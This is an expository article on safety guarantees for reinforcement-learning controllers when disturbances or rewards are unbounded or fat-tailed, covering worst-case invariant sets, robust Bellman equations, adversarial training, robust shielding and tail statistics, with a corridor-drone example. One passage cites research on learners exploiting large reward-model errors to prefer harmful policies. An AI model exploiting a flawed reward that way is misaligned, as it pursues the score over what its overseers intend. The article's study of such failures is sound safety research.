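# Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning when uncertainty is fat-tailed or unbounded

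## Uncertainty, tails and the kinds of safety guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use it to control robots and train language models. A safety guarantee for such a program is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, the program will avoid a precisely described failure, such as a car leaving its lane or a cost exceeding a budget.

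Most of these proofs assume that whatever the program cannot predict stays within a known limit. For example, they may assume that the wind never exceeds a certain speed, or that the model of the robot is never wrong by more than a certain amount. Many real quantities have no such limit, or have one too large to be useful. What a designer can prove then depends on which quantity lacks a useful limit, how fast its extreme values become improbable, and what kind of guarantee the designer wants.

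### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the program picks an action, the system moves from its current state to a new one, and the program receives a reward. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means here. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and learning is the search for the policy with the largest expected total reward.

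Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review for both control engineers and machine-learning researchers, write the same process as an equation:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action, and $w_k$ is the disturbance, an input that affects the system but that the controller does not choose. For a drone, $x_k$ contains the position and velocity, $u_k$ is the set of rotor thrusts, and $w_k$ is the gust of wind. Drawing $w_k$ at random recovers the transition probabilities of the Markov decision process. The safe states form a region $S$, such as the lane for a self-driving car.

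In reinforcement learning, the function $f$ is at least partly unknown. The program learns about it by trying actions, some of which may be unsafe. Any guarantee must therefore come from the assumptions a designer builds into the problem. Brunke and colleagues contrast control theorists, who traditionally start from a model and prove results that hold within known operating conditions, with reinforcement learning researchers, who traditionally assume little and can guarantee little about safety.

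### What can be unbounded

Classical robust control requires the disturbance to have a known, bounded support, which is the set of values it can take. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) defines its safe set as the largest region in which some controller can keep the state despite every disturbance in an estimated set. A smaller estimated set enlarges the safe region and gives the learner more freedom, but if it leaves out disturbances that can occur, the guarantee no longer holds. If the disturbance is unbounded, as when wind speed has no maximum, no bounded estimate can include every value it might take.

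Rewards and costs can be unbounded even when the physical system behaves well. The problem is then in the numbers the learner receives. A payoff may have enormous outliers, or a reward model, which is a learned function that scores outputs in place of a human judge, may make very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats such a score as true value plus error and examines the case where the error has no practical upper limit. Such an error doesn't change how a robot moves under a given policy, but it can lead the learner to prefer a policy that drives the robot through a wall.

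The uncertainty set, which contains the models or probability distributions that the designer considers possible, can also be unbounded. A robust Markov decision process optimises for the worst transition model in this set. Brunke and colleagues note that practical implementations restrict the set to certain classes of models to keep the problem solvable. The set can be unbounded even when every disturbance is bounded. For example, a designer may be sure that gusts have a maximum strength without knowing what it is. Unbounded sets also arise in statistical learning. A Gaussian process, a model that attaches an error bar to each prediction, gives some probability to errors of every size. Designers often keep only the errors within two standard deviations and treat them as a bounded set. The resulting guarantee holds with a certain probability, because the true error may be larger.

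### How fast the tail falls

Let $X \ge 0$ be the size of a disturbance or an error, and consider $P(X > t)$, the probability that it exceeds $t$. A bounded quantity has $P(X > t) = 0$ beyond some limit. A sub-Gaussian quantity may have no limit, but its extremes become improbable at least as fast as those of the bell curve. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use one formula with an adjustable exponent $\theta$:

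$$P(X > t) \le 2\exp\!\left(-(t/K)^{\theta}\right)$$

for some constant $K$. Setting $\theta = 2$ gives the sub-Gaussian class and $\theta = 1$ the sub-exponential class, whose tails fall at least as fast as an exponential. Values of $\theta$ below 1 admit heavy tails.

Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than every exponential, meaning that $e^{\mu t}P(X > t)$ is unbounded as $t$ grows for every $\mu > 0$. They prove that this is equivalent to $e^{sX}$ having an infinite mean for every $s > 0$. Chernoff bounds, the usual tool for showing that a large deviation has an exponentially small probability, are computed from that mean, so proofs that rely on them fail for heavy-tailed distributions.

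Fat tails are a subclass of heavy tails in which the probability falls only as a power of size:

$$P(X > t) = t^{-\alpha}L(t)$$

The factor $L$ changes so slowly that $L(ct)/L(t)$ tends to 1 as $t$ grows, for every fixed $c > 0$; a logarithm is an example. The exponent $\alpha$ is the tail index, and a smaller index means a fatter tail. Alcalde, Gouet and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records*, call these distributions Pareto-type, after the Pareto distribution, which is the simplest case because its $L$ is constant.

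The classes differ in which moments exist, a moment being the average of a power of $X$.

| Class | Tail | Finite moments | Average of $e^{sX}$, $s>0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | zero beyond a limit | all | finite |
| Sub-Gaussian | at most $2e^{-(t/K)^2}$ | all | finite |
| Sub-exponential | at most $2e^{-t/K}$ | all | finite for small $s$ |
| Heavy but not fat, such as $P(X>t)=e^{-\sqrt{t}}$ | slower than any exponential, faster than any power | all | infinite |
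| Fat, with index $\alpha$ | $t^{-\alpha}L(t)$ | those of order below $\alpha$ | infinite |

A distribution with tail index $\alpha$ has infinite moments of every order above $\alpha$. Whether the moment of order $\alpha$ is finite depends on the distribution, as Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz (2011) point out in *Fat-Tailed Distributions*. For the Pareto distribution, it is infinite. So a Pareto distribution with index 3 has a finite mean and variance, one with index 1.5 has a finite mean but infinite variance, and one with index 0.8 has an infinite mean.

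Noise can be unbounded without being fat-tailed, and Gaussian noise is an example. Moving the threshold from three to six standard deviations divides the Gaussian tail probability by more than a million, whereas doubling any threshold on a Pareto tail with index 3 divides the probability by only eight. But because Gaussian noise is unbounded, independent samples will eventually exceed any fixed threshold. A controller that acts 100 times a second takes about 3.15 billion steps a year, so independent Gaussian noise at each step would exceed six standard deviations, in one direction or the other, about six times a year.

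Bounded rewards are also sometimes described as heavy-tailed. A language model with a limited context can produce only finitely many texts, so the rewards for those texts have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it over its range. I think most claims about fat tails in a finite world should be read this way, though this makes them harder to refute.

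Papers use the term "heavy-tailed" inconsistently. Many papers on learning call a reward "heavy-tailed" when they assume only that its moment of order $1+\varepsilon$ is finite, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. This assumption permits fat tails with an index above $1+\varepsilon$ but does not require them, and Gaussian and bounded rewards also satisfy it. By contrast, the heavy-tailed rewards that Zhang and colleagues study have every moment finite, which excludes the Pareto distribution. Two theorems about "heavy-tailed rewards" may therefore cover quite different cases, so the moment condition in each is worth checking.

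### Kinds of guarantee

Designers ask for safety in several senses, and the senses place different demands on the tail.

- Against every disturbance in a set: the state stays in $S$ whatever allowed sequence of disturbances occurs. Probability plays no part. The usual proof finds a robust invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves under any allowed disturbance.
- With probability one, for ever: $P(x_k \in S \text{ for all } k \ge 0) = 1$.
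- With a stated probability over a finite horizon: $P(x_k \in S \text{ for } k = 0,\dots,N) \ge 1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of failure.
- On average: the expected total cost over a run stays below a budget $d$.
- On the worst fraction of cases: the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of runs stays below a limit. This average is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

Brunke and colleagues use a coarser ranking, with hard constraints at the top, probabilistic constraints in the middle, and penalties or expected-cost limits at the bottom. They state them all over a finite horizon, so even the hard constraints do not by themselves guarantee safety beyond it.

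A probabilistic guarantee can cover each step or the whole run. A chance constraint, which requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability, often applies to each step separately. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) warns that this does not ensure safety over the whole run. If each of 100 steps is safe with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, the whole run is safe with probability only about 0.37. A designer can divide the tolerated failure probability among the steps, but over a long run each step's share becomes tiny, and the proof then depends on the far tail of the noise.

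*Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance* (2022) proves that its method keeps the state within linear limits at each step, with a chosen probability, even during learning. The disturbance can be arbitrarily large but must be normally distributed, because the proof uses normality to turn the probability constraint into an ordinary inequality. For a single limit and 99% confidence, the predicted state must then stay about 2.3 standard deviations inside the limit. If the designer knows only the disturbance's mean and variance, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality requires a margin of nearly 10 standard deviations. If the tail index is below 2, there is no finite standard deviation, so the margin cannot be set this way.

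A guarantee on average damage can still allow rare, severe failures. A policy that does no damage in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 1,000 units of damage in the other meets an expected budget of one unit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends protection at each step as well, since meeting an expected budget does not make individual runs safe. A bound on the probability of failure limits how often the state leaves $S$, but not how far it goes or how much damage follows. This is often tolerable with light tails, because the state usually goes only slightly past the boundary, but with fat tails the typical overshoot grows in proportion to the threshold.

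### Two measured fat tails

Power cuts are an engineering example. In *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, Ahmad and Dobson (2025) analysed outage records from five utilities in the north-eastern and midwestern United States. They grouped overlapping outages into events, estimated each event's cost from the customer hours lost, and fitted a Pareto tail to the costliest 10% of events (5% for Utility 5).

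| Utility | Years of data | Large events | Tail index | 95% interval | Largest cost per customer served (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 572 | 0.83 | 0.76–0.89 | 5,063 |
| 2 | 17.4 | 271 | 0.73 | 0.65–0.82 | 1,095 |
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 0.75 | 0.68–0.83 | 3,523 |
| 4 | 10 | 701 | 1.00 | 0.93–1.1 | 1,954 |
| 5 | 11 | 325 | 1.47 | 1.3–1.6 | 88 |

A Pareto tail with an index of 1 or less implies an infinite mean cost, but real blackouts have a ceiling, which Ahmad and Dobson roughly put at the cost of a month-long total blackout. Cutting the tail off there makes the mean and variance finite, but they remain hard to estimate. For four of the five utilities, the standard error of the estimated mean exceeds the mean, even using every large event on record. Ahmad and Dobson conclude that CVaR, an average over the tail, is unusable on these data, although the cost exceeded with a given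 probability remains usable. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, an older analysis of power lost in blackouts of the North American transmission grid, also found an index of 1.

Stock returns have thinner tails than blackout costs. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) estimates a tail index of 2.69 from the 50 largest daily losses on the S&P 500 and 2.85 from the 500 largest. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites a study of five-minute stock returns that found 3.10 for gains and 2.84 for losses. Values near 3 are common enough that economists call the pattern a cubic law. At an index near 3, the variance is finite but the fourth moment is infinite, so a proof that assumes only finite variance could apply to stock returns but not to blackout costs.

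Neither set of figures comes from the sensors or motors of a learned controller. They are most directly relevant to reinforcement learning when these quantities would be a program's own costs, for instance when it trades shares or dispatches repair crews.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such indices. The most popular method, the Hill estimator, takes the largest observations, averages the logarithms of their ratios to a threshold, and inverts the result. It works well for an exact Pareto tail, but for other tails the threshold is hard to choose, because a low one brings in data from outside the tail and a high one leaves few observations. Cooke and colleagues drew one sample from a Pareto distribution and another from a Burr distribution, both with a true index of 1. The estimator recovered the index for the Pareto sample, but they could not read it off the plot of its estimates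 for the Burr sample. They also found that 5,000 draws from a distribution with every moment finite can look much like draws from a Pareto distribution with infinite variance.

The financial estimates show the same sensitivity. *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024) estimates a tail index of about 3 for S&P daily returns, but its results vary with the cutoff, and the maximum-likelihood estimates are especially noisy. Returns on neighbouring days are also not independent, which makes the estimates even less precise. Alcalde and colleagues propose a new estimator whose main setting, unlike the Hill estimator's, need not change with the sample size, but it still needs a threshold above which the tail begins. Nair and colleagues advise using several methods together, and note that more careful statistics overturned early claims of heavy tails in several fields, including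 one about the structure of the internet.

The largest disturbance seen so far is a poor basis for design. Hurricane Andrew, at 41.5 billion dollars, was the costliest hurricane in United States history until Katrina cost 91 billion (both in 2011 dollars). For a Pareto tail with index 1, Cooke and colleagues calculate that the largest value in a sample is more than twice the second largest with probability one half, however much data is collected. For normally distributed data, the probability falls to 0.002 with 100 observations. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) describes extending a fitted blackout tail past the largest recorded event as uncertain, but preferable to assuming that the worst has already happened. The extension depends on the tail index, which is itself uncertain. For Utility 4, ten years of records and 701 large events give an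 interval for the index that includes 1, so the data do not settle whether the fitted tail has a finite mean.

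## A controller that is safe against every disturbance up to a known size

When the data are not enough to determine how fast a tail falls, a designer can instead assume that the disturbance never exceeds some known size. The proof then only has to cover the most harmful disturbance within that limit at every step, because a controller that is safe against it is safe against all the others. The guarantee holds however the disturbances depend on one another, and it does not weaken over a long run, unlike a guarantee from a chance constraint that covers each step separately.

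### A one-dimensional example

Consider a drone flying along a corridor. Let $x_k$ be its distance from the centre line at step $k$, $u_k$ the correction the controller makes, and $w_k$ the push from a gust:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k$$

The drone is safe while $|x| \le 5$, and no gust exceeds a limit $\bar w$, so $|w| \le \bar w$.

Suppose first that the controller can make a correction of any size. If it chooses $u = -x$, the next state is $w$, which is safe whenever $\bar w \le 5$. No other rule tolerates a larger $\bar w$, because for any choice of $u$ the next state ranges over an interval of length $2\bar w$ as $w$ varies, and the corridor is 10 wide. The region $|x| \le 5$ is therefore a robust invariant set exactly when $\bar w \le 5$.

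Now suppose that corrections cannot exceed 1. The hardest positions are at the walls. At $x = 5$ the best correction is $u = -1$, which gives a next state of $4 + w$. This is safe for every allowed $w$ only if $\bar w \le 1$. Conversely, if $\bar w \le 1$, the controller can always keep $|x + u|$ at 4 or less, and the gust then adds at most 1. The region is therefore invariant exactly when $\bar w \le 1$.

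The limit of 5 exists because the controller acts before the gust arrives. If it could measure $w$ first, it could cancel a gust of any size. Measuring $w$ first would not raise the limit of 1, which exists because the controller is weak.

A small error in the assumed limit can remove the guarantee. If $\bar w$ is really 1.1, gusts of that size that always push outwards move the drone 0.1 further out each step, even with the best possible correction. Even a drone that starts on the centre line then leaves the corridor within 41 steps, so no region inside the corridor is invariant. The drone might stay safe for much longer under random gusts of up to 1.1, but a worst-case proof cannot show this.

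When the limit on disturbances is low, a learning program has room to experiment. With $\bar w = 0.5$ and corrections of at most 1, the controller only has to keep $|x + u| \le 4.5$. Every correction is allowed while $|x| \le 3.5$. At $x = 4$ the correction must be at most 0.5, and at the wall it must push inwards by at least 0.5. A filter can therefore leave the learner alone in the middle and override it near the edge. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes such switching as common practice, though it can make the motion jerky.

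### Unknown but bounded disturbances

Control theorists developed this approach in the 1960s. Hans Witsenhausen wrote an MIT report, *Minimax Controls of Uncertain Systems* (1966), and then *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems* (1968), in which both the control and the disturbance are bounded. The later paper rates each control law by its worst performance over all disturbances, which Witsenhausen called its guaranteed performance, and the aim is to find the law whose guaranteed performance is best. Schweppe's *Recursive state estimation* (1968) estimates the state of a system when the designer knows nothing about the inputs and measurement errors except bounds on their magnitude or energy. The estimate is a set of possible states instead of a single best guess.

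Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, described uncertainty by sets because a set may be easier to obtain than a probability distribution, and because some tolerances must be met with certainty. They mention spacecraft re-entry and chemical processes that must avoid a critical region.

Their method works backwards from the region $X$ in which the system must end up. It treats nature as an opponent who picks each disturbance after seeing the control. The first step shrinks the region to allow for the disturbance:

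$$E = \{z : z + w \in X \text{ for every allowed } w\}$$

In the corridor, $E$ is the interval from $-5 + \bar w$ to $5 - \bar w$. The second step is to find every state from which some allowed control leads into $E$. If the system must stay safe throughout, the designer keeps only the states that are also in the safe region, and repeats both steps for each earlier moment.

*Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) extended the method to systems that run indefinitely. A region is invariant exactly when one round of the calculation leaves it unchanged. With corrections of at most 1 and $\bar w \le 1$, the first round leaves the corridor unchanged, so it is invariant. With $\bar w = 1.1$, each round removes 0.1 from both ends, and the 41st round leaves nothing. For linear systems, the paper also showed how to compute invariant ellipsoids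 together with a simple linear control law. Such ellipsoids exist if some linear law can stabilise the system and the limits on the control are loose enough, though they may not fit inside the region a designer cares about.

The sets are harder to compute for other systems. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a common numerical approach, computes a value at every point of a grid over the state space. With 100 points per dimension, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 points and one with six needs a trillion. This growth is the main reason researchers turned to reinforcement learning to approximate the sets.

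### Robust Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually describes a system by its transition probabilities, so the uncertainty set has to contain probability distributions. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published the standard treatment of robust Markov decision processes in 2005. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, build on that work and set out its central equation. For a fixed policy, the robust value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ satisfies

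$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\left[V(s')\right]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of distributions that the designer considers possible for the next state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions the policy would take there. The infimum, written "inf", gives the value under the worst distribution in the set. For costs, where high values are bad, a supremum replaces it. If each set contains only one distribution, the equation reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation.

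The corridor fits this form if $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains every distribution that keeps the next state between $x + u - \bar w$ and $x + u + \bar w$. The worst such distribution puts all its probability on the most harmful gust. If the designer also knows something about how often strong gusts occur, the set can be smaller and the guarantee less pessimistic.

The equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the full uncertainty set is the product of the sets $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, so the worst distribution can be chosen separately for each state and action. An algorithm can then solve the problem one step at a time, but it can overestimate the risk. Suppose a robot crosses two bridges. A north wind gives it a 10% chance of falling from the first bridge and no chance of falling from the second, and a south wind does the reverse. If the wind keeps one direction all day, the risk is 10%.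 A rectangular set also allows the wind to change direction between the bridges, which raises the calculated risk to 19%.

### Where the proofs use boundedness

These proofs require a finite worst case. In the corridor, this means the shrunken target $E$ must contain at least one point. If gusts have no maximum size, $E$ is empty and no controller qualifies.

A limit on the average disturbance may not limit the expected damage. Queeney and colleagues define their uncertainty set by how much probability moves from a nominal model to another model, and how far. Suppose that probability times distance can total at most 0.1. An opponent can then shift every outcome by 0.1, or 1% of outcomes by 10, or 0.001% by 10,000. If damage grows with the square of distance, the expected damage increases without limit as the shifts become rarer and larger. Queeney and colleagues assume that a worst case exists,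 and note that restricting the next states to a compact set (in ordinary space, one that is closed and bounded) is enough to ensure this.

Compactness also ensures that the players in a worst-case game have a best move, rather than an endless series of better ones. Choi and colleagues assume compact and convex sets of controls and disturbances for this reason. Bertsekas uses compactness to extend safety from finitely many steps to infinitely many. He constructs a system without disturbances in which some states are safe for any number of steps fixed in advance, but no controller can keep the state inside the region forever. The extension to infinitely many steps is valid if the safe region and the set of controls are compact and the system responds continuously.

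The algorithms depend on bounded rewards. To solve the robust Bellman equation, a program puts a guess for $Q$ into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. If rewards never exceed $R$ in size, no value exceeds $R/(1-\gamma)$, so the largest gap between the guess and the solution is finite. Averaging and taking the infimum over the same set cannot widen that gap, so each repetition multiplies it by at most $\gamma$, which makes the update a contraction. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 repetitions reduce the gap at least a hundredfold. If rewards are unbounded, the initial gap may be infinite, and multiplying it by 0.99 would not reduce it.

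### Learning against an adversary

An early attempt to learn a robust invariant set with neural networks came from Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*. They describe the safe region by a function $h(x)$ that is zero or more exactly where the system is safe. In the corridor, a suitable choice is $h(x) = 5 - |x|$, the distance to the nearer wall. A control policy $\pi$ plays against an adversary $\mu$ that chooses the disturbances, and the value of a state is the smallest margin the controller can guarantee over all future time:

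$$V^*(x) = \max_{\pi} \min_{\mu} \min_{t \ge 0} h(x_t)$$

The states with $V^*(x) \ge 0$ form the largest robust invariant set. In the corridor, if corrections and gusts are both limited to 1, $V^*(x) = \min(4,\, 5 - |x|)$. The adversary can push a drone that starts on the centre line at most one unit outwards.

The value also satisfies a one-step equation:

$$V^*(x) = \min\left\{h(x),\ \max_u \min_w V^*(x')\right\}$$

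A state is thus only as safe as its present margin or the margin that the controller can guarantee from the next state $x'$, whichever is smaller. The update based on this equation is not a contraction, so Li and colleagues add a discount $\gamma_h$ below 1:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma_h)\,h(x) + \gamma_h \min\left\{h(x),\ \max_u \min_w V(x')\right\}$$

This version is a contraction, and its solution approaches $V^*$ as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1. For smaller $\gamma_h$, it can make an unsafe state look safe. In the corridor with gusts of up to 1.1, no state is safe forever, but with $\gamma_h = 0.9$ the discounted value at the centre is 3.2, which wrongly suggests a comfortable margin. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$ the value is $-5.9$, which correctly marks the centre as unsafe. Li and colleagues assume that $\gamma_h is sufficiently close to 1, and how close it must be depends on the system.

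The paper proves that, for a finite number of states and actions, a simple procedure converges to the largest safe set. The procedure evaluates the current policy against its worst adversary, improves the policy, and repeats. The estimated safe set never shrinks from one round to the next.

The proof does not cover the neural networks used for continuous systems. One network estimates the safety value, another learns the safest policy and a third learns the adversary. A separate policy then learns to earn reward while keeping the safety value at zero or above. Training enforces this last condition through a penalty on the average safety value over stored states, so a large margin at one state can offset a violation at another.

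Li and colleagues first tested the method on a mass that slides along a line, for which they could calculate the correct set. The control force was at most 1 and the disturbance at most 0.5. At a speed of 1, the mass needs a distance of 0.5 to stop under full braking, or 1 if the disturbance cancels half the braking force. The robust set therefore excludes some fast-moving states near the edge that would be safe without a disturbance. The learned set closely matched the correct one.

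The other two tasks were to move a cart while keeping its pole nearly upright, and to fly a simulated quadrotor in a circle between two heights. In both, the disturbance could again be up to half the size of the control. Over five training runs per task, the finished policies never violated the limits against the learned adversary. Two comparison methods, one that limits average cost and one that computes an invariant set assuming no disturbances, violated them substantially. Without disturbance, the new method earned about as much reward as the other two and had no violations.

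The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the test used the adversary that the method had learned during training. The policy had therefore been trained against it, while the comparison methods had not. The adversary was also a neural network, and there was no proof that it had found the worst disturbance. A new adversary, trained from scratch against the finished policy, would be a harder test. There were considerable violations during training, and Li and colleagues recommend training only in a simulator.

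### Robust shielding

A shield is a filter that blocks a learning program's unsafe actions during and after training. Shields usually require the exact transition probabilities that affect safety. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace these probabilities with intervals estimated from samples.

The method applies to systems whose safety depends on a finite number of states. For each state and action, it draws $N$ next states from a simulator and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, for the probability of each possible next state. The uncertainty set contains every distribution whose probabilities fall within these intervals.

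The intervals matter most for events that the samples do not contain. Suppose that the model has 1,000 unknown transition probabilities, that the designer wants 95% confidence in all the intervals together, and that a certain action never caused a crash in $N$ trials. The formula gives these upper limits on the probability of a crash:

| Trials without a crash | Highest crash probability in the interval |
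|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 20,000 | 0.0005 |

A shield that used the observed frequency would put the probability at zero in every row.

The method then calculates, for each state, an upper bound $\beta$ on the probability of eventually breaking the safety rule, assuming the best actions and the worst distributions in the set. The calculation uses a robust Bellman equation in which failure has value 1. At run time the agent starts with a violation budget $p$, the largest acceptable probability of breaking the rule. At each step it chooses an action and assigns a new budget to every possible next state, never below that state's $\beta$. The shield allows the action only if the worst-case average of the new budgets does not exceed the current budget.

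For example, suppose the budget is 0.1 and an action leads either to state A, with $\beta = 0.01$, or to state B, with $\beta = 0.3$. If the interval for the probability of reaching B extends up to 0.4, the worst-case average is $0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.126$, so the shield blocks the action. If more samples lower the top of the interval to 0.2, the average falls to 0.068 and the shield allows it. The agent can also stay within the budget by choosing at random between a risky action and a safer one.

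Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows breaks the rule with probability at most $p$. With their settings, all the intervals are correct with at least 95% confidence. This safety result holds for rewards of any size, but a second result, which limits how much reward the agent loses by obeying the shield, requires bounded rewards or a bounded total return.

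Samples alone cannot prove that an unseen transition is impossible. The designer must either know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 unknown probabilities, every trial of an action led to the same next state. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, about 1,055 trials are enough to rule out a second outcome. If the minimum is 0.01%, about 106,000 are needed. Like the limit on gusts in the corridor, this assumption excludes very rare events that the data cannot reveal.

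The finite model also changes what the guarantee covers. To model the corridor this way, a designer could divide the safe region into cells and treat everything beyond the walls as a single failed state. A gust that carries the drone slightly past the wall would then count the same as one that carries it a kilometre away.

The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level whenever the researchers could construct them. With few samples, the researchers sometimes could not, for example in a slippery version of Pacman, because the intervals were too wide for any policy to qualify. Shields based on observed frequencies often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. As samples accumulated,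 the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes. Even if none had a violation, the violation probability could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. Averaging over three random seeds helps somewhat, but the proof is still the main evidence for the robust shields. The method also needs a simulator, or earlier data, that covers dangerous actions as well as safe ones.

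### Where the bound comes from

Some limits come from physics or engineering, such as a motor's maximum torque or how far a valve can open. Hanebeck and Horn's *New Results for State Estimation* lists geometric tolerances and bounded noise sources among the uncertainties for which a designer may know a limit but no distribution. But a limit on a component may not limit the error that matters. A thermometer that reads no higher than 100 degrees is off by at least 700 degrees in an 800-degree fire.

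Other limits are the largest value on record, which a later disturbance may exceed even when the tail is light. Still others are chosen for convenience. Li and colleagues set the disturbance at half the control's range in all three of their tasks, without deriving this figure from a physical source. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it gives little indication of whether a real quadrotor would meet stronger gusts.

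Critics of worst-case control object that designers guess the limits on disturbance size, and that cautious guesses make the controller wasteful. Suppose a chemical plant earns more the closer it runs to a safety limit of 5. Raising the assumed disturbance from 0.5 to 1 lowers the highest permissible target from 4.5 to 4, which reduces earnings at every step, even if large disturbances almost never occur. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accept that conservatism is a typical limitation of robust methods, and their own shields are conservative when samples are few.

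The usual reply is that many physical quantities have a maximum, so a hard limit can be more realistic than a bell curve with no end. This is a good argument when the designer can make the controller stronger than the largest disturbance, for instance by choosing a brake that can hold the heaviest load a crane can lift. It is much weaker when the physical maximum far exceeds the controller's strength. If gusts in the corridor can reach 3 and corrections cannot exceed 1, a bound of 3 is correct but gives no guarantee. Blackout costs also have a maximum, but it is far too high to plan around.

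Designers therefore often have to choose a limit below the true maximum and accept that a disturbance will sometimes exceed it. Whether the system is then sure to recover depends on how much strength the controller has in reserve. Suppose that the drone can make corrections of up to 1 and its designer assumes gusts of at most 0.5. A single gust of 3 at the worst moment would carry the drone to 7.5. If later gusts stay within the limit, the controller regains at least 0.5 per step and returns the drone to the corridor within five steps. If the designer had assumed a limit of 1, which is the controller's full strength, later gusts within that limit could have held the drone outside indefinitely. The safety proof for either limit does not cover the gust of 3 itself. Bertsekas noted in 1972 that this formulation penalises large and small deviations equally, which may be undesirable. Two controllers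 with the same guarantee can therefore differ greatly in how far they let the system stray when a disturbance exceeds the limit.

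## Staying in a safe region when the noise has no maximum size

A designer who cannot give a maximum gust size may still know how often gusts of each size occur. As before, no part of the corridor is a robust invariant set when gusts have no maximum size. If the gusts never weaken, the drone eventually leaves the corridor with probability one. This may take seconds or far longer than any mission, and the tail of the noise strongly affects how long it takes.

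### Why failure becomes certain

Suppose that at every step, wherever the state is and whatever the controller does, the probability of leaving the safe region is at least $p$. The system then survives the first step with probability at most $1-p$. If it survives that step, it survives the next with probability at most $1-p$ again, and so on. Therefore

$$P(\text{safe for } T \text{ steps}) \le (1-p)^T$$

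For any $p$ above zero, the right-hand side tends to zero as $T$ grows.

The corridor has such a $p$ if the gusts are unbounded, independent and always drawn from the same distribution. Wherever the controller steers, the drone stays inside only if the gust falls in some interval of length 10. Because the gusts are unbounded, even the best such interval leaves a fixed positive probability that the gust falls outside it.

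Suppose that the gusts have mean zero and variance one, and that the controller can always steer back to the centre line with $u = -x$. The next position is then the gust itself, so $p = P(|w| > 5)$. For gusts that are symmetric with a single peak at zero, no other rule does better. The table compares two such distributions. One is Gaussian. The other is Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which also looks like a bell curve but has a tail index of 3. Scaled to unit variance, its density is $2/(\pi(1+w^2)^2)$, which gives

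$$p = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arctan 5 + \frac{5}{26}\right) \approx 0.0032$$

| | Gaussian gusts | Student-t gusts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of leaving at each step | 0.00000057 | 0.0032 |
| Probability of leaving within 1,000 steps | 0.06% | 96% |
| Average number of steps before leaving | 1.74 million | 309 |
| The same at 100 steps a second | 4.8 hours | 3 seconds |
| Average distance past the wall on leaving | 0.19 | 2.6 |

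Both distributions have the same variance, so a designer who measured only the variance could not tell them apart. A wider corridor helps much less against the fat tail. For large $r$, the t distribution puts a probability of about $4/(3\pi r^3)$ on values more than $r$ standard deviations from the centre. To match the Gaussian probability for walls at 5 standard deviations, the walls would have to be at about 90.

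The fat tail also makes exits worse. The wall is 5 units from the centre, and under the t distribution about one exit in eight puts the drone more than 5 units past it.

Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, state as a general rule that permanent safety is impossible when the disturbance is unbounded. The rule needs two extra conditions, both of which the corridor meets. The safe region must be bounded, and the noise must keep its strength throughout it. To see why the first condition matters, suppose that there is a wall on one side only, and that the drone starts 5 units away and retreats by 1 unit per step under unit Gaussian noise. If $d$ is its distance from the wall, the average of $e^{-2d}$ does not change from one step to the next. It starts at $e^{-10}$, and $e^{-2d}$ would have to reach 1 at the wall, so the probability that the drone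 ever hits the wall is at most $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000.

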